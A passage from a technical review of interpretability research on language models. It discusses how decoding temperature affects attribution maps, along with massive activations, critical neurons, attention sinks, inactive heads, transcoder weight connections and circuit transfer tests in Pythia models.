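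The reversal happens because a small increase in token $j$'s logit lowers the correct token's probability $p_c$ at the rate $p_c\,p_j/T$, which depends on how much probability token $j$ already has. At $T = 0.5$, the rival has 11.9% and the twenty other tokens together have 0.6%. At $T = 2$, the rival has 14.1% and the others have 62.8%. Head B suppresses these other tokens, which the decoder rarely picks at the low temperature but often picks at the high one.

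Both rankings are correct. At $T = 2$, head B raises the chance of sampling the correct token more than head A does. But both heads have the same activations at all three temperatures, so the change in ranking is not evidence that the model computes anything differently.

Decoders often also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, only the correct token and the rival remain at $T = 0.5$, and ablating head B then has no effect on the final probabilities. At $T = 2$, most of the twenty others remain too, so ablating head B changes the final probabilities again.

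The software can determine whether a measure includes the temperature. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and the OpenAI API typically return log-probabilities computed from the unscaled logits, which correspond to $T = 1$ whatever temperature the decoder uses. A map of important units built on these values can therefore change with the temperature only if the generated text changes.

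Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used both kinds of measure to look for heads that help a small Qwen model when the prompt demonstrates step-by-step reasoning. They ranked heads by the share of a logit margin that a patch recovers, a ratio of logit differences in which temperature cancels. They also ranked them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and that ranking could change with temperature. They did not vary the temperature, so the size of any such change is unknown.

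Changing the temperature in a scoring formula, which is separate from the sampling temperature, can reorder heads in real models. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) uses such a formula to find heads that attend to a relevant document more than to misleading ones. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the detected heads stayed consistent in Llama but depended strongly on the value in Mistral, where many heads attend strongly to both kinds of document.

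### How sampled text can change a map

A single different token is enough to change the activations at every later position. In Hydari and Iqbal's four-token example, two independent draws give the same token with probability 0.76 at $T = 0.5$, 0.47 at $T = 1$ and 0.32 at $T = 2$. If every step were like this one, the chance that two answers were still identical after five tokens would be 26%, 2% and 0.3%, respectively. Real models are often more certain of the next token, so their answers stay identical for longer.

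*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* measured a similar effect in model outputs. Models chose travel destinations for six combinations of airport and traveller. The entropy of their choices, which measures variety, rose with temperature in all six. The top-five lists overlapped most, by Jaccard index, at low temperatures. Because this index compares outputs, it doesn't show how much the units vary.

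Once the texts differ, the maps should differ about as much as they would for any other change of text. For instance, which retrieval heads are active already changes from one token to the next. A sampled answer that only rephrases another should change the map less than one that takes a different approach to the problem. A high temperature may also produce more mistakes or longer answers, either of which could change the map.

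### Separating the measure from the text

Researchers can separate these effects with two experiments. In the saved-text experiment, they generate and save one answer per prompt, then run the model on the same saved tokens for every temperature, changing only the temperature in the output measure. The text and activations stay the same, so any change in the map comes from the measure. If the measure is the logit difference, the rankings must be identical at every temperature, so any difference indicates numerical noise or a programming error.

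In the fresh-text experiment, researchers instead sample new answers at each temperature and score the units with unscaled logits throughout, so any difference between maps comes from the text. They need at least two samples at each temperature, because the overlap between those samples' maps is the ceiling for the comparison.

Suppose that the Jaccard index is 0.80 between two maps from samples at $T = 0.2$, 0.50 between two maps from samples at $T = 1$, and 0.60 between a map from each temperature. If a higher temperature only made the maps noisier, we would expect the index across temperatures to fall between 0.50 and 0.80, so 0.60 is no evidence that different units matter, but 0.35 would be. If we compared 0.60 only with 0.80, we would infer an effect that may not exist.

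Greedy decoding gives the same text each time it answers a prompt, apart from numerical noise, so the maps from two answers to the same prompt overlap completely, even if the map would be unstable on other prompts. Using separate sets of prompts for the two samples at every temperature avoids this.

Newly sampled text can also change what the map measures. If the output measure is the probability of each sampled token, a map at high temperature partly shows which units support unlikely tokens. Researchers can address this by ending every sampled answer with the same phrase and scoring the same correct answer after it. Dura and colleagues used "The answer is" this way to align runs with and without written reasoning. Researchers would also have to compare answers of similar length and accuracy.

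A simpler design keeps the selected parts fixed and resamples only the answers. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) did this for words that influence a model's reasoning. The researchers selected words with greedy decoding, suppressed them, and then sampled answers five times at $T = 1$. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was mostly two percentage points or less. Suppressing a fixed list of words therefore had a stable effect, but the researchers did not select the words again at $T = 1$, so we can't tell whether the list would have changed. The same design with heads would test whether heads found at one temperature still matter at another.

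### Indirect evidence

Researchers usually avoid the question by turning sampling off. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) compares the heads that attend most to an idiom with and without an explanation in the prompt, using greedy decoding for both. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which looks for language-specific neurons, uses deterministic decoding for its main measurement because sampling variance "can blur mechanistic attribution". This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the findings describe which units matter for greedy text, and people often run models with sampling.

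The closest evidence concerns how widely attention heads spread their attention. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use this spread to predict whether a model's answer is correct. For each head and token, they compute

$$1 - \sum_j a_j^2,$$

where $a_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$. The value is 0 if the head attends to a single token and approaches 1 if it spreads its attention evenly over many. Averaging over tokens gives one number per head, and a logistic regression combines these numbers into a predicted probability that the answer is correct.

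Ostmeier and colleagues trained this classifier on answers generated at a temperature below 0.0001, which is practically greedy, and tested it on answers sampled at $T = 1$. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model | Dataset | AUROC near T = 0 | AUROC at T = 1 | Accuracy near T = 0 | Accuracy at T = 1 |
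|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.94 | 45% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.89 | 38% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedMCQA | 0.74 | 0.54 | 50% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 58% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.85 | 58% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA | 0.94 | 0.70 | 39% | 12% |

On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and on HotpotQA, the AUROC changed by at most 0.05, so the link between attention spread and correctness persisted when the temperature changed. Qwen's results are more informative than Llama's because, with near-greedy decoding, Qwen writes almost 300 tokens of reasoning before its answer, which gives sampled texts plenty of room to diverge. Llama's answers to TriviaQA are only about nine tokens long. The paper also reports two AUROC values for Llama on TriviaQA near $T = 0$, 0.93 in this comparison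 and 0.879 elsewhere, and the discrepancy is as large as the largest temperature effect on these two datasets.

On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, the AUROC fell by 0.20 for Llama and 0.24 for Qwen. Ostmeier and colleagues attribute the drop to the sampled answers, whose accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But low accuracy doesn't lower the AUROC by itself, because the AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones however rare the correct ones are. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that many answers didn't match any option in the required form. If so, the classifier was tested on a kind of error that was probably rare in its training data, and the drop would be due more to that kind of error than to the heads. Ostmeier and colleagues don't test this explanation.

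Even the stable results don't show that the same heads are important at both temperatures. The researchers kept the classifier's weights fixed, so there is no second list of heads to compare with the first. If the attention spread of many heads rises and falls together, quite different sets of heads could predict correctness equally well. Refitting the classifier on answers sampled at $T = 1$ would give a second list, but either list could include heads that predict correctness without contributing to the answer.

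In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) varied the decoding settings directly, but they estimated how much each input token contributed to an output token, not how much each part of the model did. They tested temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in every combination with three values of top-p, three values of top-k and two repetition penalties. In Llama-3.1-70B, three measures of attribution quality changed by at most 0.6% to 0.8% for their method, HETA, and by at most 2.1% to 3.4% for nine other methods.

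These figures are the largest changes over all 54 combinations, so they don't isolate the effect of temperature. Quality can also stay constant while the attributions change. For example, one of the three measures is the attribution to a passage that contains the answer minus the attribution to an irrelevant passage. Attribution could shift between words within the passage with the answer without changing this difference.

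For that measure, Pramanik and colleagues scored the first token of the answer. The decoding settings could change that token but not the text before it, because the model had not yet generated anything. The result therefore provides little evidence about longer answers, where differences from sampling accumulate.

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5 on three versions of Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a hidden state instead of using attention. Their influence score adds up how strongly a token can affect the model's output at its own position and all later ones. They averaged this score over the prompt and up to 30 generated tokens, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the average and the temperature. The correlation was 0.0 for the smallest model, 0.7 for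 a larger one and −0.3 for another model of the same larger size trained on more carefully filtered text.

Mabrok and Zafari conclude that the score is largely insensitive to sampling, but their correlations compare only ranks, so they can't show how much the score changes. For example, a score that doubled at one of the five temperatures could have a correlation of 0.0, while one that rose by a thousandth at each step would have a correlation of 1. Even the correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence of a trend, because five values in random order give a correlation at least that far from zero 23% of the time. The correlations also don't measure whether the same tokens remain influential, since the average can stay the same while influence moves from one token to another.

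## Which units and connections are the same for every input?

A handful of very large values in the residual stream are the best candidates for units that are the same for every input. They stay nearly constant from one text to the next, and many models stop working without them. Ordinary neurons are far less stable, since the sets that are important in different domains overlap little. The set of attention heads that do almost nothing probably varies with the text too. Connections computed from a model's weights alone are the same for every input because the weights are fixed, whether or not the model uses those connections.

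### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an entry a massive activation if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value after the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the stream's 4,096, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. They appear in layer 2 and barely change until layer 30.

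Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, a coefficient of variation of 0.06. In LLaMA2-13B, the coefficient was 0.01. The exact edge effects that Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small often had a coefficient near 0.5. Activations and effects are different quantities, but few other parts of a language model seem to vary as little as these activations.

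To test whether the model uses these constant values, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages over other texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The later layers therefore depend on these values but not on any small variation the text causes in them, so Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to bias terms, the constants that many networks add to a layer's output.

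Zero ablation and mean ablation give opposite results about the importance of the same units. Activation patching matches mean ablation, because it gives a score of zero to any unit whose value is the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. An IOI circuit found by patching therefore can't include a perfectly constant unit, even if the model would fail without it. As a result, most published circuits leave out the most invariant units.

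### Why the dimensions are fixed

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to one or two early blocks (a block is the attention or MLP half of a layer). In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 adds the large values, and the MLP of layer 31 cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. The layers in between add comparatively little to these dimensions, so the large values persist.

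The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, after passing one of them through a smooth gate. For tokens with massive activations, the gate hardly changes what passes through it. The output is then close to a product of two linear functions, and for the affected dimensions it simplifies to

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2.$$

Here $h$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is a number that depends only on the weights and is exceptionally large for a few dimensions $k$. Normalisation gives every $h$ the same length, so for a given $k$ the output depends only on the angle between $h$ and $s$. A token whose cosine similarity with $s$ is 0.9 gets an output 81 times as large as one with a cosine similarity of 0.1.

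The affected dimensions share almost the same $s$, so a token that aligns with $s$ activates them all, and the ratios between their values follow from the $\lambda_k$. This explains why the dimensions and the ratios are the same on every text. The text still determines which tokens align with $s$.

Many models put the same special marker at the start of every text. The marker has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its vector at any given layer is the same for every text, and constancy at the first token is a trivial result in these models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* by studying Qwen3-4B, which adds no such marker, so its first token is an ordinary one that differs between texts.

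In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation arises in layer 7, where the normalisation step and the MLP both amplify the first token's vector. After that layer, the vector points in almost the same direction for inputs from several tasks. The model has apparently replaced most of the information about the first token with a constant. Shi and colleagues show this for only a few inputs, so their results don't establish how much the direction can vary.

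The exact direction doesn't seem to be essential. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked some of the dimensions that normalisation amplifies most, so that they didn't reach the attention heads. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on five benchmarks. The gains are small, but accuracy should have fallen if the model needed this exact direction.

### Models that depart from the first account

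Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zero and mean tests on many more models, with the start marker included. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of them:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
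| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The last column looks the same in every row, but the result is less informative in the lower rows. In Mistral, replacing the values with their averages preserves something the model needs. In OPT, setting the values to zero also does no harm, so the mean test shows only that the model can do without them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models depend on their massive activations, and they found no massive activations at all in OLMo-2-7B.

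These values aren't present on every input either. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models had massive activations when the text began with the start marker and none when it didn't. All the Gemma models also predicted text worse without the marker. Changing one token can therefore remove these values, but a researcher who always includes the marker would never see this.

Massive activations appear at more kinds of tokens than the first study suggested. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found them at first tokens, punctuation and words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, Owen and colleagues also found them at words such as "polished" and "cold". In every model that had massive activations, they stayed in a very small number of fixed dimensions. Across inputs, the dimension is the most stable, the value is fairly stable, and the token is the least stable.

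Massive activations also occur in image classifiers, including some without attention, as Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They propose that large values make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. When they zeroed the four largest values in a small GPT model, its accuracy fell from 63% to 26%, and the share of predictions that survived a deliberately harmful change to the input fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random values changed both figures by about two points or less. The drop in robustness is hard to interpret because zeroing the largest values also made the model much less accurate on unaltered inputs, but the result suggests that massive activations have effects beyond attention.

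### Critical neurons

A study of 21 models makes a stronger claim about invariance. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report that every model depends on a tiny set of critical neurons and that the same neurons appear whatever text the method uses. They find them in three steps:

1. Run the model on one text and record each neuron's activation.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the text 100 times, and rank the neurons by their average absolute change in activation.
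3. Set the neurons to zero from the top of the ranking, one more at a time, until perplexity is at least ten times as high.

The sets contain 3 to 45 neurons, and in six models three are enough. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to $6 \times 10^{21}$. The abstract's figure of up to 20 orders of magnitude comes from this Gemma result, although the abstract mentions it in connection with a model of 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, perplexity rose from about 10 to 22,400, roughly three orders of magnitude, which is still enough to make the output meaningless.

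Most of the neurons belong to the down-projection, the last matrix of an MLP, which produces the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. They cluster in the first and last layers.

Qin and colleagues tested directly whether their method finds the same neurons for every input, using 16 short texts and one model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. Eight texts were English passages in the style of encyclopaedia entries, news, biographies and film or television reviews. The other eight were translations of such passages into French, German, Chinese and Spanish. The researchers say the method found the same three neurons each time, although their table lists only how many it found. Apart from their language, the texts are fairly similar, and none contains code, mathematics or dialogue.

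The set of critical neurons also depends on length when the text is very short. For Llama-3.3-70B, texts of fewer than ten tokens gave between 10 and 39 critical neurons, while all the longer ones gave seven.

Transfer tests provide better evidence. Qin and colleagues used a single 30-token passage to find the neurons in each model, then masked them on two large collections of other text. Perplexity rose sharply on both. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, masking also reduced scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of programming and mathematics. The neurons are therefore necessary for a much wider range of inputs than the 16 texts. The zero scores are weak evidence of what the neurons do, because a model that can only produce repeated symbols fails every benchmark.

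### Are critical neurons constant biases?

The critical neurons and massive activations may well be the same phenomenon, because their locations match. Early MLPs create massive activations by writing huge values into a few dimensions, and late MLPs cancel them. A search for powerful down-projection neurons in the outer layers should therefore find the neurons that write and cancel these values.

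The method also favours units of this kind. It ranks neurons by the raw change in their activation under noise, so a neuron that drops from 2,500 to 0 outranks one that drops from 5 to 0, regardless of how much either affects the output. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, which is probably much larger than the entries of the embeddings in many models. If so, the noise almost destroys the text, and an activation that is constant on real text but disappears without recognisable text would get a very high score. The next step sets the neurons to zero, which is most harmful when later layers rely on a large constant.

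Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons' activations by various factors. In Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity changed as follows:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.81 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Reversing the sign of the activations does far less damage than removing them. This makes sense if the model depends mainly on their size, because a large value of either sign dominates the token's vector after normalisation. If the neurons carried detailed information about the text, we would expect reversing the sign to do more damage.

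One result suggests that the critical neurons are not just those with the largest activations. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by activation size instead of sensitivity to noise, masking up to 1,000 of the top-ranked neurons raised perplexity only modestly in three models. However, this ranking might have missed the critical neurons if it averaged over tokens, since a massive activation occurs at only one or two tokens.

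Qin and colleagues zeroed and rescaled the critical neurons, but neither test can distinguish neurons that act as constants, like massive activations, from neurons that carry information specific to the text. Setting the neurons to their average values would settle the question, because perplexity would stay normal if they were constants and rise if they carried text-specific information. Finding the same neurons on every input would be much more interesting in the second case.

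### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention from many heads even though its meaning is irrelevant to them. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Its output can still be close to zero if most of the weight goes to a token from which it copies almost nothing.

In the models that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations soon after these activations appeared. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors that heads copied from these tokens were almost identical at every later position and similar across texts, so they too worked like a bias. The researchers then trained a small GPT-2 whose heads had an explicit extra key and value to attend to. This model developed no massive activations, which suggests that they usually develop because they provide such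 a bias.

Later work suggests that massive activations and attention sinks are much less closely linked. Owen and colleagues found that the same change did not reduce the largest activation in a Llama model with a billion parameters, which was 1,512 with the extra key and value and 1,416 without them. When they replaced the model's normalisation with a different function, the largest activation fell to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either massive activations or sinks separately without making the model worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another experiment in which a change to training suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

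The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear also depends on the model. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations start two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. These results are consistent with massive activations helping to cause sinks in these models, but they don't show that sinks require them.

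The location of an attention sink is fairly stable, but how much attention a head sends there can depend on the text. For example, retrieval heads attend mostly to the first token when the model makes up an answer, and to the relevant passage when it copies one. A head can therefore have little effect on some prompts even if it is essential for others.

### Heads that do little

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for heads whose output can be set to zero with little effect. They tested 12 scores on 14 models. The most successful score divides the average length of a head's output vectors by the average for its layer. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep MMLU accuracy within about one percentage point of the original.

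The method makes a new list of superfluous heads for every forward pass, and the 12% is the average share of heads that are inactive at a time. The same average could come from a fixed set of heads or from a set that changes with the prompt. In a model with 1,024 heads, the same 123 heads could be inactive on every prompt. If each head instead had an independent 12% chance of being inactive on each prompt, 92% of the heads would be inactive at least once in 20 prompts, and almost certainly none would be inactive on all 20.

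Some heads do change in importance with the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on three heads in Llama-2-7B, in which the damage from zeroing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Three heads are too few to tell how common this is. To measure that, one would need to calculate how much the sets of inactive heads overlap between prompts and compare the result with 0.06, the overlap expected by chance between two random sets that each contain 12% of the heads.

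The list of inactive heads also depends on the score used to identify them. When 12 scores each selected about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B on the same texts, no two of the lists had a Jaccard index above 0.58. A score based on attention to the first token misses some inactive heads, because a head can spread its attention over several tokens and still copy almost nothing from any of them.

### Connections read from the weights

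Activations and attention depend on the text, but the weights don't. Transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a wide layer of features, make it possible to use this when looking for connections between features. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it writes into the residual stream. If $h$ is the MLP's input, the feature's activation and the approximate output of the MLP are

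$$a_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \text{output} \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i + c,$$

where $b_i$ and $c$ are constants.

Now take a feature $j$ in a later layer. It multiplies its own encoder vector by the residual stream, and one of the terms that make up the stream is $a_i d_i$. If we leave normalisation aside for the moment, feature $i$ therefore contributes

$$a_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

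to the input of feature $j$ at the same token. The first factor depends on the prompt $x$. The second is the same for every prompt because it contains only weights.

Suppose that a later feature R has the encoder vector (0, 1, 0.5), and that two earlier features, P and Q, have the decoder vectors (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The fixed part is $0 + 2 + 0 = 2$ for the connection from P to R and $0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ for the one from Q to R. On two prompts, the contributions might be:

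| Connection | Fixed part | Activation, prompt 1 | Contribution, prompt 1 | Activation, prompt 2 | Contribution, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to R | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Q to R | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The connection from P has a weight four times as large as the connection from Q, whatever the prompt. But Q contributes ten times as much as P on prompt 1 and nothing on prompt 2. A map of the largest contribution would therefore show Q on prompt 1 and P on prompt 2, although the weights are the same.

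Normalisation adds a second factor that depends on the prompt, because the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before each MLP. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations alone give the first token's vector a root mean square of about 46. An ordinary token's root mean square would be about 0.3 if its entries were normally distributed with the median size that Sun, Chen and colleagues report. The same activation and the same fixed part would then contribute about 150 times less at the first token than at an ordinary token.

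A feature can also influence a later feature at another token if an attention head carries its output there. The fixed part then includes the matrix the head applies to what it copies. The contribution is also multiplied by the head's attention weight, which depends on the prompt.

### What WeightLens can and can't show

WeightLens, a method for describing transcoder features, uses the fixed part. For each feature, it finds the tokens and earlier features whose vectors have an unusually large product with the feature's encoder vector, since these should activate the feature. It can also compare the decoder vector with the vectors for output tokens to find which words the feature makes more likely. The usual procedure is to collect texts that activate a feature and ask another language model what they have in common. WeightLens avoids both steps, so its descriptions don't depend on the choice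 of texts.

This works best for features that respond to particular words in any context. For example, a feature for the word "bank" should have an encoder vector that matches the embedding of "bank". A feature that responds only to the bank of a river also depends on information that attention brings in from neighbouring words, which the direct products leave out. A description based on the direct products could therefore wrongly suggest that the feature responds to every "bank".

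A large fixed part can also link features that are never active together. If P is active only in Chinese poetry and R only in computer code, P contributes nothing to R on any text where R is active, however large the product of their vectors. Conversely, many features with small fixed parts can together activate a later feature, and a list of the largest products would miss them.

Some large products arise by accident, because a transcoder has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.036. If 20,000 earlier features had random directions, the best match for a given encoder vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. A weaker connection that the model uses could rank below this accidental match.

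The list of weights is the same for any two prompts, so the invariance of the fixed part is not a finding about how the model behaves. To show that the model uses a connection over a range of inputs, researchers have to measure the earlier feature's activation on those inputs and test whether removing the connection changes the later feature. Transcoder features are sparse by design, so most of their connections will contribute nothing at most tokens.

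The constant $c$ in the transcoder's output is an exception. Apart from the effect of normalisation, it adds $c \cdot e_j$ to the input of feature $j$ on every prompt, so this connection is always in use. But patching would miss it, as it misses massive activations.

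## If two maps differ, does the model compute differently?

Low overlap between two maps is weak evidence that the model computes differently, because several sets of units can reproduce the same behaviour. High overlap is also weak evidence that it computes the same way, since a head that ranks highly on two kinds of prompts may have a different function on each. Moving circuits or activations from one condition to the other and measuring their effect there gives better evidence.

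### How to read a transfer test

A transfer test runs a circuit found under one condition on inputs from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two versions of a task in which Pythia-160M has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. One version has ten irrelevant tokens (distractors) in the middle and the other has none. The table gives the accuracy of circuits from each version:

| Source of the circuit | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
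|---|---|---|
| Prompts without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0.54. The circuit from prompts without distractors does worse than the other circuit on both kinds of prompts, so its 12-point deficit on prompts with distractors is not enough to show specialisation. If the circuits were specialised, they would do better on average on the kind of prompt they came from. They average 87.6% on those prompts and 84.7% on the other kind, a difference of only about three points.

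### Copying rare and common tokens

The main experiment varied how common the tokens were. Each prompt has five tokens, then a target, then ten distractors, then the same five tokens again, after which the model should predict the target. The tokens are random words, so the copying rule is the same whichever words appear.

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words by their frequency in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text. They used four frequency bands of 703 lower-case words each, with matched word lengths, and a control condition that sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They used three fresh datasets per condition and five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

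They extracted the circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens stand in for the repeated five. It then removes the edge permanently if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\right) < \tau,$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the full model's output distribution, $C$ is the set of edges still in place, and $p_{C \setminus \{e\}}$ is the output distribution when edge $e$ is also removed. They set $\tau$ once per model, on the control condition, so different thresholds can't explain differences between bands.

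| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different token-frequency bands share about 54% of their edges, while two from the same band share only about 56%. Most of the mismatch between circuits therefore comes from noise in sampling and extraction. The small gap between same-band and cross-band overlap is statistically reliable in every model, so token frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps. But it barely affects performance, since circuits lose only one to three points of accuracy on other bands. Within a model, the overlap between two circuits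 was nearly uncorrelated with how well they transferred.

Transfer is less symmetric when the bands are grouped. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% on the more common tokens, while circuits from the two more common bands reach only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the rare-token circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. They found support for this in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The copying result still suggests that rare tokens need some edges that common tokens don't.

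### The shared core

The edges selected in all five conditions aren't enough to do the task. They recover 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Including every edge selected in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models larger than 70M, so the edges found in only one or two conditions add almost nothing further.

The strict core also contains 85–100% of the standard copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads record which token came before each position, and induction heads use that record to find and copy the target.

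Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band help other bands 81% to 97% as much as they help their own. They define these edges as ones selected in a single condition, but the test appears to have included others. Adding the edges to the strict core raised accuracy by 0.12 in the smallest model and 0.76 in the largest, and in all five models this gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. That would happen if the test added every circuit edge outside the core, including edges shared by three or four conditions. If so, the percentages measure how well whole circuits transfer and are little evidence about edges found in only one band.

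Circuits had a small advantage on their own band, 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, which was statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it a side effect of using values from corrupted prompts, because it disappears when they set the removed edges to zero. But in the three largest models, zero ablation also cuts the gain from the added edges to less than 0.005, which leaves almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in these models is larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but not statistically significant. The results therefore don't rule out a modest dependence on token frequency.

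### Keeping too many edges

A transfer test is only informative if it removes the edges that aren't in the circuit. Many studies instead keep all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes two, this source-level test keeps all 100, while an edge-level test keeps two.

In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core, which is an incomplete circuit, has an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this inflation for the strict core ranged from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M to 85 in Pythia-1.4B. The full circuits have less room to improve because they already score well in the edge-level test. But a source-level test can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect, and such a circuit would then also seem to transfer well.

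### Swapping activations between prompts

Interchange interventions test the model without an extracted circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the model on one prompt, replaced the residual stream vector at the final position with the one from another prompt, and checked whether the model now predicted the other prompt's target. In the four larger models, it did so 96% to 99% of the time at the layer where the swap worked best. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

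This supports a shared representation of the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model finds the answer. In three of the five models, the swap worked best at the last layer, where the vector at the final position almost completely determines the next token, so a swap there transfers a finished answer regardless of the steps that led to it. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, two layers remain after the swap, so the result is slightly more informative. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the target.

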